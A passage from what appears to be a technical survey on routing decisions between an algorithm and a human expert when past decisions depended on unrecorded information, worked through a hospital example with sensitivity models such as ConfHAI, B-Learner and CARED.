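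Theorem 3 assumes that the true propensities given X and U are known. In practice they are not, because U is unrecorded, so the algorithm that Gao and Yin propose has to work with a range of possible values. The theorem therefore provides a standard for judging a router but does not explain how to learn one.

The earlier training method by Gao and colleagues assumed that there were no hidden confounders, and the human was useful mainly because the model was misspecified. Gao and Yin contrast this with their own setting, where the human complements the model mainly because of the hidden confounders, U. Gao and Yin conclude that humans "may be irreplaceable" even alongside the optimal policy for the recorded facts.

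### How far the human is irreplaceable

The remark is correct, but only when X is fixed and the human is skilled enough. In the worked case, no redesign or retraining would lift the algorithm above 1, so the doctor with p = 0.8 will outperform it for as long as the record stays the same. She may become replaceable once the hospital starts to measure what she sees. The doctor with p = 0.6 sees the same veins but is not skilled enough, and is already replaceable.

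Suppose that the hospital installs a sensor for excess fluid and adds its reading to the record. The sensor is right with the same probability for patients with and without the condition. The doctor does not look at the reading, and her mistakes are independent of the sensor's. There are now two kinds of record, positive and negative, and the doctor has an information gap for each:

| Sensor accuracy | Information gap after a positive reading | Information gap after a negative reading |
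|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

A sensor with an accuracy of 0.6 changes little, and the doctor should still see everyone if her time is free. At 0.8, the sensor is as accurate as the doctor, but she remains useful after a negative reading. One in five of those patients has the condition, missing it carries a penalty of 2, and she catches most of the cases the sensor missed. Sending her only these patients gives an average of 1.28, compared with 1.2 for the algorithm using the sensor alone. If her time costs 0.2 per case, the gain of 0.16 per patient she sees doesn't cover it. At 0.9, she doesn't do better than the algorithm for any group of patients.

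The doctor's skill is the same throughout the table, but the best policy that uses X improves because X now contains more information. Her advantage over that policy shrinks unevenly, so a hospital that records more facts will usually need to retrain its router before it can do without its doctors.

How quickly this happens depends on which facts a system can record. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is speeding it up. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that decisions belong with the person on the spot, because much of what that person knows cannot be passed on to a central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI turns more of this local knowledge into data. Software digitises old archives, and systems learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts and eye-tracking. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive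 which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but executives can now learn this from detailed sales data.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also count patterns that AI finds and no person could list, such as those in protein structures. In the terms used here, finding new patterns in existing records closes a model gap but not the information gap. Their other examples do show facts moving from U to X, but sales data are easier to collect than a doctor's impression of a patient. Some facts may also be left out on purpose. Charusaie and colleagues mention privacy rules as a reason an expert may have information the AI lacks.

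### Confounding acts twice

So far, we have assumed that the algorithm learned the right policy except that it doesn't use U. In practice, it learns from the doctor's past decisions, and if those decisions depended on U, the algorithm can also learn the wrong way to use X. The hidden fact U then gives the doctor an advantage and also biases the policy trained to replace her.

A small change to the worked case shows both effects. Suppose that leaving alone a patient without excess fluid is worth 1.5 instead of 1. A cautious doctor treats all the patients who have the condition and half of those who do not. Out of 400 patients with the same record, the results are as follows:

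- The 200 with the condition all receive the drug, and each has an outcome of 2.
- Of the 200 without it, 100 receive the drug and have an outcome of 0.
- The other 100 without it go untreated and have an outcome of 1.5.

The 300 treated patients average 1.33 and the 100 untreated patients average 1.5. Inverse propensity weighting again leaves these averages unchanged. An analyst who trusts them will choose a policy that treats no one.

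| | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Estimate from the records | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.375 |

The untreated patients did well because the doctor had left untreated only people who did not need the drug. Under the new policy, people who do need it will also go without it, and the average outcome will be 0.75. Treating everyone would have given an average of 1, so the model gap is 0.25. The information gap is 0.375, so deferring every case would gain a total of 0.625 per patient before costs.

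The router makes the result worse because it compares the doctor's 1.375 with the algorithm's estimated 1.5 and sends every case to the algorithm. A wrong estimate can make the router choose wrongly even when the algorithm's policy is right. With the original outcomes and the doctor with p = 0.8, treating everyone is the right policy for X, but its value estimated from the records is 1.6 instead of 1. A router that relies on this estimate will send the cases to the algorithm, even though the doctor averages 1.2.

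More data of the same kind does not help. With four million patients instead of 400, the averages in the modified case would still be 1.33 and 1.5, and the analyst would only be more confident in them. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) explain the general reason in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. When there is hidden confounding, observational data do not determine a policy's value, because several values fit the same records, however many there are. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, had already warned that policies learned as if there were no hidden confounding can do harm. They tested their more cautious method on decisions about hormone replacement therapy, where they could check the results using a randomised experiment.

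Confounding can also bias a model's estimates without the human having any useful information. Hess and colleagues give the example of race, which may affect a patient's access to treatment but is typically missing from patient records. If race influences both who gets a drug and how patients fare, it biases the estimates. But a doctor whose choices reflect unequal access may have no useful clinical information to add. Finding that something outside the record influenced past decisions is therefore not a reason to leave future ones to the human.

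### Comparing the remedies

The modified case shows that a model gap can arise even when the class of models is rich enough. The learned policy may fall short because its class is too simple, because it had too few past cases to learn from, or because those cases misled it. Each remedy helps with some of these problems and leaves others alone:

| Remedy | Model too simple | Too few past cases | Past choices depended on U | U missing for new patients |
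|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer model | Helps | Can make it worse | No effect | No effect |
| More records of the same kind | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Randomised trial | No effect | Helps if large enough | Removes the bias | No effect |
| Recording U | No effect by itself | No effect | Removes the bias, once new records build up | Helps |
| Keeping the human | Avoids the loss | Avoids the loss | Avoids the loss | Keeps the advantage |

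A randomised trial separates the two effects of confounding most clearly. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, treated and untreated patients have excess fluid equally often. The analyst correctly estimates that treating everyone averages 1 and treating no one averages 0.75, and so picks the right policy for X. But the trial does not show which future patients have excess fluid, so the doctor's information gap is still 0.375. Trials are also often infeasible or unethical, as Hess and colleagues note, so hospitals turn to past records.

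Besides consulting the human, only recording U supplies the missing information. Recording it costs money and takes time to help, because a new field on a form is empty for every past patient, and a policy trained on the old records inherits their bias. Shah and colleagues point out that their measure of decision value applies to any source of information, including a second reader or an extra test. In the original worked case, a sensor with an accuracy of 0.75 would raise the best average from 1 to 1.125, so it is worth 0.125 per patient. Consulting the doctor with p = 0.8 is worth 0.2. If the sensor costs 0.01 per patient and the doctor costs 0.1, the sensor is the better purchase even though the doctor knows more.

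Keeping the human helps with every problem in the table, but only in cases where H(x) − c exceeds A(x). If the hospital keeps her for every case, it doesn't need to estimate the algorithm's value, but it pays for her time throughout and gets worse results in the cases the algorithm would handle better. To divide the cases between them, it has to compare her results with the algorithm's, which reintroduces the bias.

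The choice among these remedies depends on which gap is larger, and comparing the doctor with the existing algorithm cannot show which it is. The doctor's lead of 0.2 could come from seeing the patient's neck veins or from the algorithm's crude model. When the correct answers are available, as they were in the test by Gao and colleagues, a reasonable check is to enlarge the model and see whether the lead shrinks. With confounded records, the estimate of the algorithm's performance is uncertain, so tests for private information need a different method.

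### What a stronger AI model changes

A stronger model trained on the same records can close the part of the model gap that comes from using too simple a model class. It may also reduce the apparent information gap. Suppose excess fluid leaves a faint trace in the blood tests that an older model missed. The doctor seemed to know something outside the record, but part of it was in the record. By definition, B(x) includes everything that can be inferred from X, so the true information gap was smaller than the doctor's lead over the older model suggested.

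Amin and colleagues model this process by treating knowledge as a large collection of independent, equally good clues for estimating a quantity. Whoever uses more clues has a smaller expected error. The AI can access some clues, such as test results, but not others, such as certain physical observations. It improves by using more of the clues it can access.

Suppose there are 100 clues, 60 of which are in the record. One doctor uses 30 clues from the record and 20 from outside it. She does better than an AI that uses only 20 of the recorded clues, but worse than an AI that uses all 60, because her 20 private clues don't make up for the 30 recorded clues she overlooks. Her advantage over the first AI is a model gap, which ends when the model improves. Another doctor uses the same 30 recorded clues and all 40 of the others, for a total of 70, so no AI confined to the record can do better than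 she does.

Amin and colleagues expect that full automation will eventually perform best if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using its advice. The people they consider treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence, so they count the clues they share with it twice. In their model, however, the AI stops improving when it runs out of clues it can reach. By their formulas, the doctor with 70 clues does better than the AI alone even when the AI uses all 60 recorded clues and she double-counts the 30 they share. Automation does better in such a case only if the AI gains access to new clues.

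New sensors can provide that access, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge, and so can a stronger model. In a test with crowd workers who labelled sentences from scientific papers, Gao and Yin converted each sentence into numbers with GloVe, an older method of representing words as vectors. The workers read the sentences themselves, so they had information that the conversion lost, such as how word order affected meaning. That information was outside X for the algorithm, but a model that reads the sentence directly would have it in X. Similarly, a system that reads free text can use a doctor's typed notes, while one that uses only the coded fields of a health record cannot. Neither system has access to what the doctor sees in the neck veins unless someone writes it down.

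## Routing by worst case when past decisions used unrecorded information

If doctors decided every past case, a hospital can calculate their average result directly from its records, as long as the doctors who receive future cases decide as they did before. It has to estimate the algorithm's result from cases in which doctors chose whom to treat partly based on unrecorded information (U).

In the worked case, four in five patients treated by the doctor with a skill of 0.8 have excess fluid, so treating everyone appears to average 1.6. Untreated patients average 0.8, and four in five of them don't have excess fluid.

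| | Estimate from the records | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 1.6 | 1 |
| Treat no one | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both estimates for the algorithm are too high, because the doctor tends to choose each action for the patients it suits. A naive router therefore keeps the cases, at a loss of 0.2 per patient. The bias can also go the other way. Kallus and Zhou note that a drug looks less effective than it is if doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients. A naive router would then hand over too many cases.

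A more cautious router assumes a limit on how strongly the unrecorded information U influenced past decisions. It finds the lowest average outcome the algorithm could have within that limit, and defers to the human if this is below the human's known average.

### A limit on the influence of hidden facts

In 2006, Tan, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, proposed what statisticians now call the marginal sensitivity model. It concerns the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. Let e(x) be the propensity given the record alone, and e(x, u) the propensity given both the record and U. For a chosen number Γ of at least 1, the model assumes that

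1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, knowing U would not change the odds, so there is no hidden confounding. Larger values allow more of it. In the worked case, the doctor treats half of all patients, so the odds given the record are 1. The odds are 4 (80% to 20%) for patients with excess fluid and 1/4 for the others, so the true Γ is 4. The analyst doesn't have to say what U is or how it affects the outcome. Dorn and Guo (2021) add in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that the analyst doesn't have to specify the number of hidden facts either.

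Inverse propensity weighting would remove the bias if each treated patient had the weight 1/e(x, u). Nobody can calculate that weight without U, but the limit on the odds also limits the weight. Since 1 divided by a probability equals 1 plus 1 divided by its odds, the correct weight must lie between

1 + (1/Γ)(1/e(x) − 1) and 1 + Γ(1/e(x) − 1).

With e(x) = ½ and Γ = 4, the range is 1.25 to 5. The correct weights are its endpoints: 1.25 for treated patients who have the condition and 5 for those who don't.

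To find the worst case for treating everyone, the analyst gives the lowest permitted weight to the treated patients who did well and the highest to those who did badly, then divides by the total weight. Of the treated patients, 80% had an outcome of 2 and 20% had an outcome of 0, so the lowest possible average is

[0.8 × 2 × (1 + 1/Γ)] / [0.8 × (1 + 1/Γ) + 0.2 × (1 + Γ)] = 1.6 / (0.8 + 0.2Γ).

This worst-case average is 1.6 at Γ = 1, 1.33 at Γ = 2 and 1 at Γ = 4, where it equals the true average. The worst case for treating no one is always half as high, so the algorithm has no better option. Once Γ exceeds 8/3, or about 2.67, the worst-case average falls below the doctor's 1.2 and the system correctly defers. If the doctor's time costs 0.1 per case, the system defers only once Γ exceeds 3.27.

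The doctor with a skill of 0.6 averages 0.9. The treated patients now average 1.2, and the worst case for treating everyone is 1.2 / (0.6 + 0.4Γ). At the true Γ of 1.5, the worst case is 1, and the system correctly keeps the cases. But if the analyst sets Γ above 1.83, the worst case falls below 0.9, and the system hands the cases to the doctor, who does worse than treating everyone would.

The same calculation for other levels of skill gives:

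| Doctor's skill | Doctor's average | Naive estimate of treating everyone | System defers if Γ is above | True Γ | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.83 | 1.5 | Keep |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.11 | 2.33 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.67 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 4.33 | 9 | Defer |

A more skilful doctor makes the naive estimate more wrong, because she is better at picking out the patients who benefit. Γ must therefore be larger for the system to defer to her.

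With the true Γ, the system makes the right choice in every row because, in this example, the real confounding distorts the estimate as much as Γ allows. Suppose instead that the doctor treats 80% of patients with red slippers and 20% of the rest, and that slippers are unrelated to excess fluid. Treating everyone still averages 1, the doctor averages 0.75, and the naive estimates are correct. An analyst who learns how strongly the doctor reacts to something unrecorded, but not that it is irrelevant, might set Γ to 4. The worst case would then be 0.4, and the system would defer every case, losing 0.25 per patient.

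### Why the records cannot settle Γ

Two different hospitals can produce the same records. In the first, the doctor has a skill of 0.8, as before. In the second, the doctor decides whom to treat by tossing a coin. There, 80% of all patients would get an outcome of 2 with the drug and 80% would get 1 without it, with the rest getting 0 in each case. Both hospitals treat half of their patients, and in both, 80% of treated patients have an outcome of 2 and 80% of untreated patients have an outcome of 1. Both doctors therefore average 1.2, but treating everyone would average 1 in the first hospital and 1.6 in the second, so only the first hospital should defer to its doctor.

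No one can distinguish the two using such records, however many there are. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) proves in general that the data do not determine how the propensity depends on the unseen potential outcome. The paper recalls a case where this mattered. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that the evidence strongly supported a protective effect of dietary carotenoids against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who did not. The likely explanation is that people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

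Choosing Γ therefore takes knowledge from outside the records. In one common approach, the analyst leaves out one recorded fact, such as age, re-estimates the propensities, and sees how much the odds of treatment change. A specialist then judges whether doctors are likely to have responded to any unrecorded fact that mattered as much. When Kallus and Zhou did this with data on hormone replacement therapy, leaving out most variables changed the odds by factors between 0.8 and 1.2. Age and a few other strong predictors of treatment changed them more. An unrecorded fact of ordinary importance would therefore correspond to a Γ of about 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.8.

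Even after this comparison, the hidden fact could be stronger than the recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses, for a related method, that such benchmarks do not limit how strong the actual confounder could be unless the researcher makes the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded variables.

*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* still recommends that researchers use benchmarks to apply what they know about familiar confounders. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (2018) similarly relies on prior knowledge of the field, with recorded variables as a guide to scale.

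The assumption that private information resembles recorded information is especially doubtful in deferral, because a hospital considers calling the doctor when she may see something more informative than the record. In the worked case, only doctors with a skill above 2/3 are worth calling, and their true Γ is above 2. A hospital that sets Γ to 1.25 has in effect assumed that its doctors' private information is too weak to make them worth calling in such a case.

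Another approach is to find the Γ at which the decision changes and ask whether confounding that strong is plausible. Zhao and colleagues trace this reasoning to a 1959 study of smoking by Cornfield and others. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield's group calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times more common among smokers than among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely. For the doctor with a skill of 0.8, the question is whether something outside the record could multiply or divide her odds of treating by more than 2.67. This is easier to answer than what the exact value of Γ is, but it helps only if the answer is clear.

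Whoever answers must also know which odds to compare. Tan's marginal sensitivity model compares patients who have the hidden condition with the average patient with the same record. An older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum compares two patients with the same record. The doctor's odds are 4 for a patient with excess fluid and 1/4 for a patient without it, so the same behaviour gives a limit of 16 in Rosenbaum's model and 4 in Tan's. A specialist asked how much excess fluid changes the odds may naturally answer 16.

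### Cautious policies without a human

Kallus and Zhou developed the worst-case approach for algorithms that decide every case themselves. Their method looks for the policy that improves most on a baseline, usually the current standard of care, under the least favourable weights that Γ permits. If no policy improves on the baseline under those weights, the method keeps the baseline.

In the worked case with p = 0.8, suppose the baseline is to treat no one. At Γ = 4, treating everyone averages at least 1 and treating no one averages at most 0.94, so the method recommends treatment. Above Γ = 4.45, the two ranges overlap and the method returns to treating no one, which has a true average of 0.5. This is no worse than the baseline, as the method guarantees, but patients get half of what treating everyone would have given them.

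Kallus and Zhou's test on hormone replacement therapy used two studies with opposite results. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among the women receiving the therapy that the researchers stopped that part early. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. Their outcome combined systolic blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied to make the therapy more or less worthwhile.

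When the therapy was bad for almost everyone, the cautious method avoided the harm that ordinary methods caused, but it could not improve on treating no one. With a moderate bonus, the therapy benefited some women but not others. The ordinary methods still did harm, while the cautious one improved on the baseline at moderate values of Γ. When the therapy was good for almost everyone, the cautious method did worse than a policy that ignored hidden confounding.

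They also propose a way to measure the harm from choosing the wrong Γ. The analyst trains a policy for each of several values, then calculates each policy's worst case under all the other values. In the hormone data, a policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do substantial harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy trained with 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker. This shows the trade-off, but someone must still decide which values are plausible.

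*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers a different standard of caution, which compares a policy with the best one available instead of with a baseline. If the treatment effect could be either positive or negative, the best choice under this standard is to treat a random share of patients. For example, if the effect is between −1 and 3, treating everyone could lose 1 per patient, and treating no one could lose 3. Treating a random three quarters of patients limits the average loss to 0.75 per patient in either case. The hospital could also defer to a human decision-maker, whose average result it already knows.

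### Adding the human

Gao and Yin bring the human into this worst-case comparison with a method called ConfHAI. Let φ(x) be the probability that the router sends a case with record x to the human, and W the unknown weights. With higher outcomes better, the estimated value of the team is

(1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ)(Yᵢ − c) + Σₐ [ Σ Wᵢ(1 − φ(xᵢ)) π(a | xᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ Wᵢ ],

where the sums inside the square brackets cover the past cases in which the human took action a. The first part is the human's recorded results minus the cost of a human decision, and it contains no unknown weights. The second part is the algorithm's estimated result. The method subtracts the value of a baseline and looks for the policy and router whose improvement is largest under the least favourable weights. A higher Γ lowers the worst case for the cases the algorithm keeps without changing the human's results, so it tends to move cases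 to the human.

The choice of baseline can reverse this. Suppose the doctor has a skill of 0.8, Γ is set to its true value of 4, and her time is free. If the baseline is that she decides every case, deferring changes nothing and treating everyone could lose 0.2, so the system defers. If the baseline is to treat everyone, keeping the cases changes nothing. The average for treating everyone could be as high as 1.88, so deferring could apparently lose 0.68, and the system keeps the cases. Patients then average 1 instead of the 1.2 they would average if the doctor decided, although the system again does no worse than its baseline. For a hospital whose doctors now decide every case, the natural baseline is their current practice.

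### Finding the worst case and improving on it

Each past case has its own unknown weight, but the worst combination of weights is easy to find. Kallus and Zhou proved that it is enough to sort the cases within each action by how much they contribute to the estimated improvement. Cases below some cut-off get their highest permitted weight, and cases above it get their lowest.

Take ten treated patients from the worked case, eight with an outcome of 2 and two with an outcome of 0. At Γ = 4, each weight can be anything from 1.25 to 5. The estimate for treating everyone depends on how many patients, starting with the worst outcomes, get the high weight:

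| Patients with the high weight | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.16 |

The estimate falls to a single lowest point and then rises. A computer can therefore find the right cut-off quickly, even with many thousands of cases, by repeatedly narrowing the range that contains it.

Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the worst weights for the current policy and router. The second holds those weights fixed and slightly adjusts the policy's and router's parameters to increase the estimated improvement. With the doctor as the baseline and Γ = 4, treating everyone has an estimated value of 1 under the weights from the first step, compared with 1.2 for the doctor, so the second step raises φ. Repeating the two steps moves φ towards 1.

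The procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, because the objective can have more than one peak. In simulations without a human, Kallus and Zhou started from 15 random points, kept the best result, and used the baseline if none of them guaranteed an improvement.

### Choosing among several humans

Gao and Yin also developed a version that chooses a particular human for each case. Suppose two doctors with skills of 0.8 and 0.6 each see a random half of the patients. Their results average 1.05, so a router that can't choose between them gains only 0.05 over treating everyone. A router that can choose the better doctor gains 0.2, if she has time for all the cases.

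To learn which doctor is better, the system must compare them on similar patients. The doctor with a skill of 0.8 would average 1.6 if she saw only patients with excess fluid and 0.8 if she saw only patients without it. If a receptionist sends visibly swollen patients to one doctor, the records will exaggerate that doctor's advantage. Γ does not protect against this, because it limits how much U affects treatment, not how much U affects which doctor a patient sees.

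### What the guarantee requires

Kallus and Zhou proved that, with high probability, a learned policy's true loss relative to the baseline is at most its estimated worst case plus a margin for chance. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of past cases, so four times as many cases halve it. Because keeping the baseline has an estimated loss of zero, the method should never do noticeably worse than the baseline. If the estimated worst case is better than the baseline by more than the margin, the policy is an improvement, with the same high probability. Gao and Yin apply the same idea in their guarantee for a team.

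The proof assumes that outcomes stay within known limits and that policies are not too flexible for the amount of data. The baseline must be among the options the method can choose. Errors in the estimated propensities widen the margin. Most importantly, Γ must be at least as large as the true value. If it is too small, the correct weights may lie outside the permitted range and the guarantee no longer holds. For the doctor with a skill of 0.8, treating everyone has a worst case of 1.33 when Γ is set to 2, and the system keeps cases it should hand over.

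The method also requires that every action had some chance of occurring for every patient, even given U. A very good doctor can violate this condition. Suppose the doctor in the worked case never makes a mistake. All treated patients then have an outcome of 2, and no choice of weights can bring their average below 2. The worst case for treating everyone is therefore 2 at any finite Γ, compared with the doctor's 1.5, so the system never calls her, even though treating everyone would actually average 1.

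The cautious doctor from the modified case in the previous section causes the same problem. She treats every patient with excess fluid, so all her untreated patients have an outcome of 1.5. The method therefore assigns treating no one a value of 1.5, however large Γ is, and ranks it above the doctor's 1.375, although treating no one would actually average 0.75. Reweighting can change how much each recorded outcome counts, but it cannot add the bad outcomes that the doctor prevented. A hospital should therefore be suspicious if one action has almost no bad outcomes in a kind of case where doctors use both actions. The action may be safe for everyone, or the doctors may be very good at choosing who gets it.

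### Tests of the method

Gao and Yin tested ConfHAI on synthetic data, home-equity credit data, data from a stroke trial, and the sentence-labelling task described earlier. Only the sentence task used decisions by real people, the crowd workers, and the other tests used simulated decision-makers. The stroke trial had assigned treatments at random, so the researchers had to create the confounding themselves. In the sentence task, converting the text to numbers created the confounding.

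Gao and Yin report that the method reduced the effects of unobserved confounding and improved the human-AI team's performance. The tests are good evidence that the method can use private information when it exists, but weaker evidence about doctors or loan officers, because researchers decide what hidden knowledge a simulated expert has. Researchers who create the confounding can also know its strength, whereas a hospital has to guess Γ.

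### Tighter bounds

The worst case in these methods is often lower than any value consistent with the records. Dorn and Guo showed this for Zhao and colleagues' bounds, which use the same kind of normalised weights. In the worked case at Γ = 2, the least favourable weights are 1.5 for the treated patients who did well and 3 for those who did badly, an average of 1.8. These weights cannot be correct, because half of all patients received the drug and the correct weights must therefore average 2.

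Without such combinations, the worst case at Γ = 2 rises from 1.33 to 1.4. The value of Γ above which the system defers rises from 2.67 to 3 for the doctor with a skill of 0.8, and from 1.83 to 2 for the doctor with a skill of 0.6. If Γ is at least as large as the true value, a tighter bound can prevent only unnecessary deferrals, but if Γ is too small, it can also prevent correct ones. For example, if an analyst set Γ too low, at 2.8, for the better doctor, the system would correctly defer with the loose bound but keep the cases with the tight one.

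The difference can be much larger when the record predicts the outcome well. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples with Γ = 2, the data limit the average outcome under treatment to between −0.27 and 0.27. If the recorded variable has a standard deviation of 3, the older bounds extend to at least ±0.85. The correct weights must balance every recorded characteristic between the treated patients and the whole population, but Dorn and Guo proved that one check per bound is enough, using a particular quantile of the outcome for each kind of record. If the analyst estimates that quantile badly, the range is too wide, not too narrow. Hess and colleagues later used sharp bounds, the tightest that the data and Γ allow, to learn policies.

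Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, call worst-case policies without deferral overly conservative and argue that ConfHAI's weights can make its results unstable. Results are least stable where doctors rarely took an action. If doctors treated only 2% of the patients with a given record, a treated patient's usual weight of 50 can become anything from 13.25 to 197 at Γ = 4. A single bad outcome can then determine whether the system defers every case of that kind.

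## Routing by ranges of possible treatment effects

The methods in the previous section search for the worst weights and the best router together. Other methods work in two steps. They first use Γ to find the lowest and highest average outcome that each action could have for a given kind of record. They then use these ranges to decide whether the algorithm or the human should act. The second step is harder to get right because the first step gives a range for each action but not for the human.

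### Finding the ranges

To estimate what treating everyone would achieve, a hospital needs to know how the untreated patients would have fared, on average, with the drug. Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, use a result by Dorn and others that limits this missing average. If μ is the average outcome of the treated patients with a given record, the untreated patients' average under treatment must lie between

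μ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × (average of the worst outcomes) and μ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × (average of the best outcomes).

The worst and best outcomes are the lowest and highest 1/(Γ + 1) of the treated patients' outcomes. If Γ is 1, both limits equal μ. As Γ grows, the extreme outcomes get more weight and the range widens.

In the worked case, with a doctor whose skill is 0.8 and the true Γ of 4, the treated patients average 1.6. The worst fifth of them have an outcome of 0 and the best fifth have an outcome of 2. The untreated patients would therefore average between ¼ × 1.6 + ¾ × 0 = 0.4 and ¼ × 1.6 + ¾ × 2 = 1.9 with the drug. Half of all patients are in each group, so treating everyone averages between ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1 and ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.9 = 1.75. The same steps give the range for treating no one:

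| | Lowest average | Highest average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Treat no one | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

These ranges are sharp, meaning that no narrower ranges would be safe given the records and Γ. Oprescu and colleagues' B-Learner estimates sharp ranges for the treatment effect when the record contains many facts. It combines a model of outcomes with a model of propensities so that small errors in one have little effect on the estimated ranges if the other is accurate. In 50 simulations, it needed only a few hundred cases to do about as well as a version that was given the true propensities and outcome distributions.

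### Deferring when the effect could be zero

The treatment effect for a kind of record is the average outcome with treatment minus the average outcome without it. Its lowest possible value is the lowest possible average with treatment minus the highest possible average without it. In the worked case, the lowest possible value is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, and the highest is 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25.

Under a simple rule, the system recommends treatment if the whole range of possible effects is above zero, recommends no treatment if it is all below zero, and defers if it includes zero. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) proposed this rule in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*. Their ranges account for both hidden confounding and cases where the model knows too little about a patient, either because the data contain few similar people or because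 similar people almost always received the same action. To allow for this lack of knowledge, they train several neural networks, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar patients, and extend each end of the range by two standard deviations of the networks' estimates.

The rule fails in the worked case. The range from 0.125 to 1.25 excludes zero, so the system treats everyone, and the average outcome is 1. It would have been 1.2 if the doctor had decided. Treatment is better on average for patients with this record, but it improves the outcome by 2 for those with excess fluid and worsens it by 1 for the others. The doctor is useful because she can often tell these patients apart, but a range for the average effect does not show how much individual effects vary.

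Jesson and colleagues also describe a way to use the rule without choosing a single Γ. For each case, they find the smallest Γ at which the range reaches zero, and they defer the cases with the smallest values first. In the worked case, this value is 9 for the doctor with a skill of 0.8 and 4 for the doctor with a skill of 0.6. If these doctors worked on separate wards with otherwise identical patients, the system would defer the less skilled doctor's cases first. The more skilled doctor has fewer bad outcomes among the patients she treats, so treatment looks more reliably beneficial in her records.

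The rule can also make the system defer cases that it should keep. The doctor from the previous section treats 80% of patients with red slippers and 20% of the rest. Slippers have nothing to do with excess fluid, so he averages 0.75. At Γ = 4, the true strength of his reaction to slippers, the effect could be anywhere from −0.06 to 1.06. The system defers, although treating everyone would average 1.

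Most tests of the rule have not measured this kind of mistake. Jesson and colleagues used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of intensive child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. They kept the real facts about the families, simulated the outcomes, and hid one fact that influenced those outcomes. The more cases they deferred, the fewer wrong recommendations remained among the rest. Ranges that covered all three kinds of ignorance worked better than ranges that covered only some. Oprescu and colleagues repeated the test and found that the neural-network version of the B-Learner performed about as well as the earlier method.

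Both groups counted errors only among the cases the system kept. This fairly measures whether the system identifies when its own recommendation is doubtful, but it ignores what happens to the deferred cases. Besides sending those cases to an expert, Jesson and colleagues suggested using a safe default treatment, collecting data on similar people, or recording more facts. These are sensible responses to doubt about an effect, and none of them needs a skilled human.

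The rule can also defer a large share of cases at moderate values of Γ. Oprescu and colleagues applied their method to 9,915 people in a 1991 American survey to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k), an employer-sponsored retirement plan, affects wealth. At a Γ of about 1.8, roughly half of the ranges extended below zero, even though earlier studies that assumed no hidden confounding had often found a strong positive effect.

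### CARED and its three costs

A router that is meant to choose between an algorithm and an expert needs some measure of the expert's results. Ghoummaid and Shalit include one in CARED, short for Causal Action Recommendation with Expert Deferral. Their method adapts Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which requires correct labels, by replacing the labels with costs. Each past case has a cost for treating, a cost for not treating and a cost for deferring:

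- Cost of treating = highest average without treatment − lowest average with treatment.
- Cost of not treating = highest average with treatment − lowest average without treatment.
- Cost of deferring = lowest average for the action the expert did not take − the outcome that followed the expert's action.

The first two measure how much the system could lose, on average, by choosing the wrong action. The third is low when the expert's patient did well compared with what the other action might have achieved. This conservative version uses the lowest average for the other action, while the optimistic version uses the highest, which raises the penalty for deferring and so makes the system defer less often. Ghoummaid and Shalit call it optimistic because it assumes the model's estimates are likely to be right.

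In one of the paper's examples, the outcome range is 5 to 9 with treatment and 1 to 4 without it. A particular patient's outcome would be 6 with treatment and 2 without. Treating has a loss of 4 − 5 = −1, and not treating has a loss of 9 − 1 = 8. If the expert treated the patient, the loss from deferring is 1 − 6 = −5 in the conservative version and 4 − 6 = −2 in the optimistic one, so deferring has the lowest loss. If the expert left the patient untreated, the loss from deferring is 5 − 2 = 3 or 9 − 2 = 7, so treating has the lowest loss. In both cases, the choice with the lowest loss leads to treatment, which is better for this patient.

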